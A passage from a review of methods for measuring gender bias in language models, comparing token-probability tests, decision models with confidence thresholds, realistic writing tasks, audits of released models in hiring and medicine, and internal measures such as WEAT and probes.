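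Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests treat avoiding pronouns. The generation version counts a response as correct if it repeats the person's name and uses no pronoun, while the probability version requires the model to favor one pronoun. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, often avoided pronouns for people who use "xe".

The researchers also read 2,400 of the continuations and found that the first-pronoun rule missed errors later in the text and sometimes counted a pronoun that referred to someone else. It also missed misgendering without pronouns. For example, a model was told that Elizabeth's pronouns are he/him/his but wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl". So the generated text was not a fully reliable standard for judging the probabilities.

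#### Textual entailment

*Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) compares token probabilities with textual entailment, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the unbiased answer is that "Riley is just confused" neither follows from "Riley is nonbinary" nor contradicts it. The study covers stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, so its results may not apply to stereotypes about women and men.

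The researchers tested the same stereotypes both ways on nine older models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families. The token-probability score works like the CrowS-Pairs score. The entailment score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotype as more likely to follow for the targeted group than for the comparison group. The ideal for both is 50. The table shows four of the models before and after further training on tweets from the affected community to mitigate bias.

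| Model | Token probability, before | After | Entailment, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base Uncased | 74.5 | 41.1 | 62.5 | 51.4 |
| BERT Large Cased | 70.7 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa Large | 71.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 | 65.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8 | 38.7 | 59.9 | 72.4 |

For BERT Large Cased, the mitigation looks successful when measured by token probability but harmful when measured by entailment. Across six of the models and their variants, token-probability scores explained at most 33 per cent of the variation in entailment scores under any of the eight scoring formulas tested.

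The entailment scores also have weaknesses as a standard. The eight formulas often gave conflicting results, and only 5 of the 28 pairs had an R² above 0.5. The models also had to be trained on the entailment task after the mitigation, which may have undone or altered some of its effect. Felkner and colleagues conclude that neither measure is better in all cases and recommend using both, together with tests of the final application.

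### When software acts on the top answer

Some software uses a model's probabilities without generating any text. Decision models take a question with fixed options, such as whether to approve a request, and return a probability for each option. The software then usually acts on the most probable one. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six of these models for gender bias. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, is closed. The other five are open: Perplexity's pplx-decider, Cloudflare's clef-flash, IBM's granite-switch, Jared Palmer's Kev and Liquid AI's d1.

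#### Swapping the gender

The main test has 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Havinga varied the person's age, race and gender, which gave 3,150 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they described a woman or a man.

Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men. The differences were small, between 0.05 and 0.10 in log-odds. An increase of 0.10 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent. Non-binary people had a similar or larger advantage over men in the same five models. The sixth model, d1, showed no significant difference between women and men.

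Swapping the man for a woman changed the top answer in 34 to 110 of the 3,150 pairs, or 1 to 3.5 per cent, depending on the model. Most changes were from no to yes, but pplx-decider's went in both directions and d1's were more often from yes to no. Some of Jev's changes are noise, because repeating identical requests also changed 1.4 per cent of its answers. The open models gave the same answer every time a request was repeated. In nearly all the changed pairs, the model had low confidence in at least one of the two answers.

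#### From a slight preference to a one-sided result

Havinga also showed the models short phrases in the style of a child's writing, such as "Today we lerned about volcanos in class", and asked whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child wrote them. Eight of the phrases had no gender cue. When Havinga compared only "girl" and "boy", clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59. But when Havinga took the most probable answer each time, 89 per cent of the answers that named a girl or a boy were "girl".

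This happens because the top answer is the same however large its lead. If "girl" has a probability of 0.59 for every phrase, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces "girl" 59 per cent of the time, while taking the top answer produces it every time. But if the probabilities for three phrases are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.97, the average is still 0.59 and only one of the three top answers is "girl". Taking the top answer therefore exaggerates a preference only if the preference is fairly consistent across questions.

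Another of Havinga's tests shows both effects. The models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable four acts (insults, harassment, abuse and torture) were against a woman or a man as a way to prevent a disaster. In all 120 combinations of model, act and disaster, the average rating was higher when the victim was a man. When Havinga used only the most probable rating, the gap disappeared in 35 combinations but grew in some others. Jev's gap for harassment to prevent a nuclear apocalypse went from 1.7 to 4.5 points.

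On ambiguous BBQ questions, pplx-decider's average probability for the stereotyped person was 0.65, while 81 per cent of its top answers that named a person named the stereotyped one. This comparison is less clear because the average covers all 570 questions, but the 81 per cent covers only the 43 in which the model did not answer "unknown". Those 43 may be the questions with the strongest stereotypes.

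#### Confidence thresholds

The makers of these models recommend acting only on confident answers. With k options, Havinga calculated confidence from the highest probability, p_max:

confidence = (k × p_max − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. Havinga used a threshold of 0.5, which TypeSafe AI gives as an example. At this threshold, the top answer to a BBQ question with three options needs a probability of at least two thirds. The table shows the effect on ambiguous gender questions.

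| Model | Answers naming a person | Stereotyped share | Answers kept | Stereotyped share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-switch | 347 | 76% | 212 | 85% |
| clef-flash | 190 | 76% | 79 | 85% |
| d1 | 124 | 72% | 30 | 67% |
| Kev | about 74 | 59% | 0 | – |
| pplx-decider | 43 | 81% | 16 | 100% |
| Jev | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The threshold removed many biased answers, but four models still named someone, and in three of them the remaining answers were more one-sided. Those three tended to be more confident when they followed a stereotype. The fourth model, d1, kept only 30 answers, and pplx-decider's 100 per cent is based on 16 answers.

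A threshold can reduce the number of stereotyped answers even when their share rises. For granite-switch, stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to 180, and answers that went against the stereotype fell from about 83 to 32. If the software treats the rejected answers as "unknown", the model's BBQ bias score improves from 0.32 to 0.26. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to the rejected cases. Fewer people are affected by a stereotyped answer if a person reviews those cases without bias, but the threshold has no effect if the software uses the top answer anyway.

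#### How far the results apply

The preference for "girl" depended on the lack of a neutral option. When Havinga added "can't tell", clef-flash, Jev, Kev and d1 all chose it for every phrase without a gender cue. Havinga wrote the eight phrases and did not check with other people that they were free of gender cues. The decision test used only one question wording, and none of the tests involved software in actual use.

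The results also depended on how the model's answers were read. Granite-switch named a person in 61 per cent of the ambiguous BBQ questions through its decision interface, but in only 9 per cent when Havinga read the probabilities of the answer letters through its ordinary text interface. The decision interface appears to use an additional trained component, so the two results may come from different computations. Qwen3.8-27B, the general model on which pplx-decider is based, allows a closer comparison of probabilities and generated text. It attributed the uncued phrases to a girl 42 per cent of the time by answer-letter probabilities and 44 per cent in generated answers. But the gap between male and female victims of torture was 1.5 points by probabilities and 0.6 in generated answers.

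### Choosing a measure for the question

Havinga, like Subramonian and colleagues, advises measuring a model in the way people or software will use it. For a program that sorts applications or routes complaints, that means counting top answers at the program's own confidence threshold, because an average probability could make the program look nearly neutral when its decisions are one-sided. For a system that ranks existing texts, the relevant measure is their relative probabilities.

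To measure gender bias in a chatbot or a writing assistant, researchers need to sample whole texts at the temperature and length the product uses. They also need a scorer they have checked against human labels on the same kind of text. Token probabilities can't replace sampling and scoring whole texts, because a character's gender may depend on any word in the text.

Token probabilities are most useful for detecting small changes in a single word or a short answer. Suppose a mitigation lowers the probability of "girl" from 0.59 to 0.52 for every phrase. The probabilities show clear progress, but it would probably not be detectable from ten samples per phrase, and the top answer is still "girl" every time. If another mitigation lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, every top answer switches to "boy", although the model has hardly changed. A study that reports both the probabilities and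 the top answers can distinguish these cases.

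## Realistic writing tasks and audits of released models

Decontextualised tests measure bias with short, artificial prompts, such as asking a chatbot which of two strangers is bad at maths or having it continue the phrase "accountant is". Few people write prompts like these. Researchers who rely on the tests assume that a model with a low bias score will also show little bias in ordinary use. Two studies checked this assumption by comparing short tests with longer writing tasks. Other researchers audit released models directly, for instance by having them screen job applicants.

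### A short test and three writing tasks

In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Lum, Anthis and colleagues call decontextualised tests "trick tests" and recommend "RUTEd" (Realistic Use and Tangible Effects) evaluations instead. They examine whether the two kinds of test give similar results.

Their short test, which uses only token probabilities, comes from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. The researchers give the model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". They add up the probabilities of 11 male next words, such as "he" and "boy", do the same for 11 female words, and rescale the two totals to add up to 1.

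The three writing tasks cover the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. In the first, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, for example, a carpenter. In the second, it writes a user persona, a sketch of a fictional customer that designers use when planning a product. In the third, it writes a short paragraph with many pronouns for people learning English. Lum and colleagues took these tasks from media discussions because there is little public data on what people ask models to do. They argue that stereotyped stories could influence which jobs children think are open to them, and that one-sided personas could lead designers to overlook some customers.

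Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task. The researchers classed a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. They left out texts without gendered pronouns. They then calculated three scores, each an average over the occupations:

neutrality = average of |p_m − p_f|

skew = average of (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = average of (p_s − p_a)

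Here p_m and p_f are the shares of male and female texts, or the rescaled probabilities in the short test. The share that matches the occupation's majority gender is p_s, and the share that goes against it is p_a. If 27 of a model's 30 carpenters are men, carpenter contributes 0.8 to all three averages. If 27 of its 30 nurses are women, nurse contributes 0.8 to neutrality and stereotype but −0.8 to skew. Skew therefore measures how far a model defaults to one gender, while stereotype measures how strongly it associates jobs with their majority gender. Neutrality increases with either bias, so despite its name, a higher score means a less neutral model.

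The comparison covers three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The table shows the rank correlation between the short test and each writing task, on a scale from −1 to 1, like Kendall's tau.

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

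The nine correlations average 0.12. Lum and colleagues also checked whether the short test identifies the least biased model. Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter one was least biased on every short-test score. The writing tasks gave the same result in three of nine comparisons, which is the average expected from random picks. Among all seven models, the short test and the writing tasks identified the same model in none of the nine comparisons, where random picks would match about once.

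An earlier version, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), reached the same conclusion with a slightly different short test. It measured stereotyping with WinoBias sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", in which the model has to work out who "he" is. The published version dropped these sentences and added two models, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers could not get next-word probabilities for the new models, so they compared them only on the writing tasks, and the comparison with the short test still covers seven models.

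#### How much seven models can show

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The correlation of 0.57 for skew in bedtime stories could be a coincidence or reflect a fairly strong relationship that the study was too small to confirm.

The choice among three Llama 2 models is even weaker evidence. If the short test identified the least biased of three models half the time, it would still match three or fewer of nine independent comparisons in about a quarter of such studies. The nine comparisons here are not independent, because they use the same three models. The study therefore does not establish that short tests are useless for choosing a model. Lum and colleagues conclude more cautiously that there is not yet evidence to justify using such tests as proxies for bias in real use.

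Two features of the scoring also affect the comparison. For skew and stereotype, Lum and colleagues treat the lowest value as the least biased, even if it is negative. A model that made every character a woman would have a skew of −1 and rank as less biased than one that wrote equal numbers of women and men. Random variation also inflates the neutrality score, as it did the APD that Gao and Kreiss used, but the short test has no such error. A perfectly balanced model would have an average neutrality score of about 0.15 with 30 texts per occupation and about 0.10 with 64, the number the Flan-PaLM models wrote.

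#### Disagreement among the writing tasks

The models' rankings also differed between writing tasks. The rank correlation, averaged over the three scores, was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises. These figures include GPT-4 and Mixtral.

This makes it harder to attribute the short test's poor predictions to its artificiality. If bias in a model's bedtime stories does not predict bias in its personas, no single test could predict both well, however realistic it was. Gender bias may differ from task to task, or the models may be so similar that their ranking is due to chance. Either way, a developer who wants to know whether a model writes stereotyped bedtime stories has to examine the stories themselves.

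The short test did better at showing which jobs a model associates with women or men. In the appendix, Lum and colleagues compare the 40 occupations within each Llama 2 model, using ten wordings of every prompt. When they averaged over the wordings, the correlation for skew between the short test and the writing tasks ranged from 0.33 to 0.66 across the nine combinations of model and task, and all nine correlations were statistically significant. In both the short test and the writing tasks, the models associated housekeepers and receptionists mostly with women, and carpenters and construction workers mostly with men.

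The same analysis gave mixed results for the stereotype score. In the two smaller Llama 2 models, the correlations with the short test were between 0.67 and 0.89 for personas and English exercises, but −0.65 and −0.35 for bedtime stories. The negative correlations could arise if a model defaults to male in the short test but to girls in its stories. Male-dominated jobs would then look the most stereotyped in the test, and female-dominated jobs would look the most stereotyped in the stories.

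Rewording the prompts also changed scores on the short test more than scores on any of the writing tasks. This may be because longer prompts can be interpreted in fewer ways. But Lum and colleagues wrote all the prompts themselves, and they warn that nobody has validated the tasks as realistic. They write that a teacher worried about gender balance in classroom examples would need to test for that specific use.

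### Story continuations compared with BBQ

Lum and colleagues avoided BBQ because its questions are hard to turn into longer tasks, but Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) found a way in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*. In one BBQ item, a man and a woman drop out of graduate school. The disambiguated text adds that the man plans to get married and adopt children, while the woman has a chance to work for an uncle. Jin and colleagues changed this so that "one" plans to get married and "the other" has the job opportunity, then asked the model to continue the story. GPT-4 read the result and answered the original BBQ question of who decided to pursue a different career. The answer shows whether the story assigned the two roles according to the stereotype, against it, or not at all.

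The model continued each story twice, with the two people introduced in a different order each time. Jin and colleagues call a pair of stories neutral if neither story makes clear which person has which role, or if the roles depend only on the order. To calculate the bias score, they take the pairs that are not neutral, subtract the share of stories that go against the stereotype from the share that follow it, and divide the result by the total number of pairs.

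Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, produced neutral pairs 55 to 69 per cent of the time in English and 49 to 61 per cent in Korean. A model that assigned the roles at random in every story would already reach 50 per cent, because its two stories would cancel out half the time. The bias scores were positive for all ten models, from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and from 0.13 to 0.25 in Korean.

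The researchers used linear mixed-effects models, a form of regression that accounts for groups in the data, to compare results on the stories with results on ambiguous BBQ questions. A positive coefficient would mean that language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the other.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy and neutral stories | −0.019 (p = 0.703) | −0.056 (p = 0.033) |
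| BBQ bias and story bias | 0.015 (p = 0.832) | −0.102 (p = 0.048) |

In English, BBQ scores had no detectable relationship with story scores. In Korean, models that scored better on BBQ scored slightly worse on stories, but neither Korean result would remain significant after correcting for four tests. There is therefore stronger evidence that BBQ scores fail to predict story scores than that better BBQ scores predict worse story scores.

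Jin and colleagues also report that, within a family of models, the more capable ones tend to show less bias on BBQ and more in stories. OpenAI's models fit this pattern. Their story bias in English rises from 0.124 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.150 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.161 for GPT-4o. Anthropic's models do not fit it in English, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.103 and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.157.

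The "unknown" option could explain why the two tests disagree. A capable model can keep its BBQ score close to zero by choosing "unknown", but a story doesn't offer that option. To develop two characters, a writer eventually has to make clear which one is getting married, and the prompt allows either choice.

These results combine all the categories in the benchmark, nine in English and 12 in Korean, including age, religion and disability. Gender identity had the fifth-highest average bias in the English stories. The coefficients for gender alone could differ.

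### Rewriting texts that people wrote

People also use language models to rewrite their own text. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether models add or change someone's gender when rewriting it. They paid 100 native English speakers to write 640 short texts, with slang, typos and emojis, about people such as a firefighter, a "Mrs. Thompson" or somebody called Leslie. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote the texts in a journalistic or humorous style.

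When the original used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered word, and the added pronouns followed stereotypes. In one case, a social worker of unstated gender became "the nice lady". For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", the models added "he" more often than "she".

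Whether some of the edits Kotek and colleagues count as errors really are errors depends on their rules. In one text, GPT-4o changed "they", referring to Mrs. Thompson, to "she". This ignores the writer's choice of pronoun, but "Mrs." strongly suggests a woman, and some editors would make the same change. The social worker is a clearer case of error because nothing in that text indicated a gender.

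### An audit of ten released models

An audit tests a finished model as customers receive it, usually on a task that resembles a decision or service people might use it for. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, audited ten models from nine companies, released between April 2025 and June 2026. They used the ordinary website or app for nine models and a developer interface for Mistral Small 4. They kept the default settings and opened a new temporary chat for every prompt.

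Their first task uses phrases in a child's spelling, like those Havinga later gave to decision models. "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" is a feminine phrase, and a similar one about a Superman figure is masculine. The researchers asked each model to imagine the writer and give a name, an age and a gender. They used 20 pairs of phrases and gave each model every phrase ten times. As a check, three of the pairs stated the writer's gender.

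In the second task, the models rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model got each of the four questions 50 times.

The table's first two columns show how often a model went against the stereotype, counting non-binary writers as half. The other columns show average ratings for a female and a male victim.

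| Model | Feminine phrase, boy | Masculine phrase, girl | Abuse, woman / man | Torture, woman / man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.8% | 19.8% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.32 / 7.00 | 6.94 / 6.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.5% | 1.48 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% | 4.87 / 7.00 | 6.74 / 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.8% | 39.1% | 4.12 / 4.78 | 4.84 / 6.20 |
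| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% | 1.04 / 6.10 | 1.22 / 5.44 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16.0% | 13.5% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 31.5% | 3.8% | 7.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 / 7.00 | 5.08 / 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% | 4.79 / 5.06 | 5.00 / 5.10 |

#### Who wrote the phrase

Bolzoni and Capraro tested whether the first two columns differ. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen gave a feminine phrase to a boy more often than a masculine phrase to a girl. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral did the reverse, but Sonnet's result was no longer significant without the three pairs that state a gender. The other five models showed no significant difference.

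A model can show no difference between the two kinds of phrase and still stereotype. Grok matched the stereotype more than 90 per cent of the time for both, so it passed a test that looks only for asymmetry. A model that ignored the stereotypes and produced equal numbers of girls and boys would have about 50 per cent in both columns, apart from the phrases that state a gender. All ten models were below 50 per cent in both. They all tend to link dolls with girls and action figures with boys, but they differ in which gender they favour when they depart from the stereotype.

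#### Violence against women and men

Seven of the ten models rated violence against a man as significantly more acceptable than violence against a woman in at least one comparison, and none showed a significant gap in the other direction. GPT-5.5 nearly always rejected the abuse of a woman and mostly accepted the abuse of a man. Across the ten models, the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that abuse is more strongly linked than torture to public debate about violence against women.

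Of the three models without a gap, DeepSeek always chose 7 and the other two always chose 1, so the scale could not have revealed a slight preference in any of them. Refusals may also hide part of the gap. Gemini declined to answer eight times and Claude Fable 5 declined 16 times, always when the victim was a woman. The researchers excluded these cases from the averages, although a refusal could be a strong form of disagreement.

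This part of the study repeats one question 50 times, so the very small p-values show only that a model's answers to that exact wording differ reliably between a female and a male victim. They do not show that the difference would hold with a new wording, and the experiments on rewording give good reason to check. Even the 0.27-point gap for Claude Fable 5 is statistically significant, though it has little practical importance.

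The study tests the products people use, but few users would ask them these questions. Its clearest result is that the gap between female and male victims varies by product. The gap was large in GPT-5.5 but absent in Copilot, which runs on a model from the GPT-5 family, so an audit of either one alone would have missed this variation.

### Audits of hiring

Hiring audits are closer to real decisions. Economists have long sent employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to language models. They took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and invented candidates with matched education and work history. A model saw one posting and one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Thirteen models each judged 48,048 pairs of a female and a male candidate at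 a temperature of zero.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected men for interviews 1.92 percentage points more often than women. It selected only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, and gave both candidates the same answer in the other 95 per cent. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, while Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. The smallest of these ten gaps, for Gemma-4-31B, was not significant after a correction for testing many models.

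Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. There is good evidence that the later models generally favour women, since those models come from several companies, but the evidence that earlier models favoured men comes from a single model. The audit also used one prompt, and its yes-or-no answers miss smaller changes in probability.

Other audits also found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. But the preference can change with the question, even for the same résumé. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) gave seven older models 120 real, anonymous résumés, varying the candidate's name or pronouns. Separate prompts asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire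 them and how much to pay them.

Averaged over the models, women were 14 per cent more likely than men to get the job, and most models also rated them as more qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay. The gap was under three cents on the dollar overall, and the largest was 11 cents, in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs. An audit of hiring alone would have found an advantage for women and missed the lower pay.

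Gerszberg and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by telling the models to treat all candidates fairly, in line with company values of diversity, equity and inclusion, or by asking them to explain their answers. Neither approach worked consistently, and asking for explanations made the models 15 to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone.

In some hiring tests, models favour men. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) used 332,044 real job postings and asked mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. Most of the models tended to choose men, especially for better-paid jobs. They recommended women less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in female-dominated ones, and their choices also followed traditional stereotypes in response to the wording of the advertisement.

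### An audit of medical reasoning

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 patient descriptions in which sex should not affect the first steps of a diagnosis. They gave the descriptions to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model, ten times per condition.

When the description left out the patient's sex and the models had to choose, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70 per cent of the time and Gemini 36 per cent, with the other two models in between. All results here are for a temperature of 0.5 unless stated otherwise. All four models always called the psychiatric patients female and the cardiology patients male. However, the 50 descriptions covered 44 specialties, most with only one or two descriptions each, so these results may come from individual cases. When the models could decline to answer,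 GPT-4o mini always did and the others did 58 to 84 per cent of the time, much as models do when BBQ offers "unknown".

In the test more relevant to medicine, Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex and asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses. They combined the ten answers for each sex into one list and compared the lists for women and men. At least one diagnosis differed in 58 per cent of the comparisons for Gemini and DeepSeek, 66 per cent for Claude and 78 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

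Some of these differences would occur even if the models ignored the patient's sex, because the answers were sampled. The study's methods do not include comparing two sets of answers for the same sex, which would show how large this effect is. It is probably substantial, because the overlap between GPT-4o mini's lists for women and men fell from 0.76 to 0.50 (where 1 means the same five diagnoses) when the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

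Some diseases are more common in one sex, so a list of possible diagnoses can reasonably change with the patient's sex, even if the first tests a doctor orders would be the same. To find harmful differences, clinicians would need to judge whether the changes make the list worse for women or for men.

### Why the direction changes with the task

Stories and texts rewritten by models mostly show stereotyped characters, while models choosing between people often favour women. One model can show both patterns, because the first concerns stereotyped associations and the second concerns different treatment.

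The gender a model assigns to unknown writers is a poor guide to whether it will judge harm to a man or to a woman as more acceptable. In the audit by Bolzoni and Capraro, Qwen3.6 leaned towards male writers, attributing a quarter of the feminine phrases to boys and none of the masculine phrases to girls. In the moral dilemmas, it always rejected the abuse of a woman and always accepted the abuse of a man. Mistral leaned towards female writers, but it also judged torture of a man as more acceptable than torture of a woman.

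Counting characters can give a different impression of bias than examining how they are portrayed, because a collection of stories can have mostly female characters and still portray the women as warm and the men as competent. Bolzoni and Capraro cite one study in which ten models wrote about more women than men across occupations, and another in which ChatGPT's stories reproduced human stereotypes about warmth and competence.

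The amount of information in the prompt may explain part of the disagreement between hiring studies. Gao and colleagues gave each model a full profile to judge, identical for both candidates. *Who Gets the Callback?* made the model choose between two equally qualified candidates, so it had mainly their gender and the job posting to go on, which makes the task resemble a test of stereotypes about the job. But a forced choice does not always favour men, since the models that Marcuzzi and colleagues tested mostly chose women when they had to decide between two people. The studies also used different models, so we cannot attribute the disagreement to task design alone until someone tests both designs on the same models.

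### Unknown causes and untested uses

The audit by Gao and colleagues is more relevant than a BBQ score to an employer who plans to screen applications with one of these models. It measures the decision the employer cares about, on real job postings, in percentage points of interviews gained or lost. A similar audit using the employer's own prompt and applications would be even more relevant.

The same audit cannot show why the later models favour women. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies overcorrected an earlier preference for men when aligning their models. That would fit their results, but the models also differ in size, training data and age, and the audit did not vary these separately. Bolzoni and Capraro point out that outsiders cannot access the training data, fine-tuning and safety measures that might explain the differences they found. To identify a cause, researchers need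 versions of one model that differ in a single respect, such as the model before and after a mitigation.

Each result also applies to a particular version of a product. Bolzoni and Capraro learned from Microsoft Copilot only that it used a model from the GPT-5 family, so nobody can be sure of repeating their test on the same model. Their work on Claude Fable 5 stopped halfway when US export controls suspended access to the model in June 2026. After access returned in July, they compared the torture ratings from before and after the break and found no significant difference. Companies can also change a model without a visible interruption, and an auditor who tested it only once would not notice.

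Each audit also covers only a small part of what people do with a model. Gerszberg and colleagues found opposite results for hiring and pay using the same résumés, so a hiring audit is weak evidence about medical advice or bedtime stories. Lum and colleagues recommend building future tests from records of real use, such as WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. All the studies in this section instead used prompts from researchers, and even the human-written texts in *ProText* were made for the test.

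Real conversations would show which requests are common enough to matter, but they would not be enough to measure whether a model treats women and men differently. Women and men may ask for different things, so differences in the answers could come from the questions. To avoid this, researchers could take a real request, change only the gender it mentions, and compare the answers, using repeated answers to the unchanged request as a baseline.

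## Measures of what a model encodes, and whether they predict its output

Output tests and audits do not show whether a mitigation removed a model's gender associations or only kept them out of its text. Researchers therefore also measure encoded bias, using the vectors inside the model. Such a measure can stand in for an output test only if the two are correlated. Since 2020, several teams have tested this, with results ranging from no relationship to a very strong one.

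### The word embedding association test

Caliskan and colleagues introduced the best-known internal measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in 2017. They modelled it on a psychological test of the associations people make between words, and designed it for word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. WEAT measures this similarity with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

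The test needs four word lists. For stereotypes about jobs, these could be stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs, male words such as "he", and female words such as "she". Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, set out the calculation. Each job t first gets a score:

s(t) = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words

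The effect size then compares the two lists of jobs:

effect size = (average s of the male jobs − average s of the female jobs) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the jobs

Here is an invented example with two jobs in each list:

| Job | Cosine with male words | Cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Plumber | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
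| Receptionist | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The male jobs average 0.10 and the female jobs −0.20, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.16, so the effect size is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how far apart they are. If a mitigation shrank all four scores to a tenth of their size, the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the effect size would still be 1.9.

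WEAT depends on word lists that represent only the intended concepts. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found that the lists no longer did so when translated into Spanish. Nearly all the nouns for both science and art, such as "ciencia" and "novela", are grammatically feminine, and sharing a grammatical gender is enough to make words' vectors closer. The team had to rebuild the lists, often replacing nouns with adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

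Today's language models give "nurse" a different vector in every sentence, so adapted versions of WEAT put each word into a supposedly neutral template, such as "This is the nurse", or take it from ordinary text. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested whether the templates are neutral by using each one to measure bias on 20 random sets of professions. Neutral templates should have ranked the sets in roughly the same order. When the team used one vector for the whole sentence, many templates barely agreed, and "There is the nurse" and "The nurse is there" had a slightly negative correlation. Using the vector for the word itself gave more consistent results.

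### Projection onto a gender direction

A second method is to find a line in the vector space along which female and male terms separate. According to Delobelle and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) found such a gender direction by applying principal component analysis to pairs such as "woman" and "man". This analysis finds the lines along which data vary most, and a single line accounted for most of the variation due to gender.

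A word's position on this line is its projection:

projection(w) = w · g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Suppose the space has two dimensions and g is (1, 0), pointing towards the female terms. If "nurse" is (0.3, 0.9) and "plumber" is (−0.2, 0.7), their projections are 0.3 and −0.2, so "nurse" lies on the female side and "plumber" on the male side.

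This method relies on a single direction to represent gender, but that direction captures only part of it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that removing the gender direction from word embeddings hardly changes which words are neighbours. Stereotypically female jobs still cluster together even when none of them has a projection towards "she", so a projection of zero does not show that the associations are gone.

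### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal representations while leaving the model unchanged. To look for gender, they might give the probe the model's vector for each of several thousand biographies and train it to predict whether the person is a woman or a man. If it succeeds on biographies it was not trained on, the vectors must contain information about gender. Unlike a projection, a probe can combine many directions, and it needs labelled examples rather than lists of stereotyped words.

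Accuracy can be a misleading score for a probe, because a powerful one can memorise its training examples. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, therefore measured compression. They trained the probe on growing portions of the data and tested it each time on the rest. A probe that predicts gender well after only a few examples makes it possible to record all the gender labels in fewer bits:

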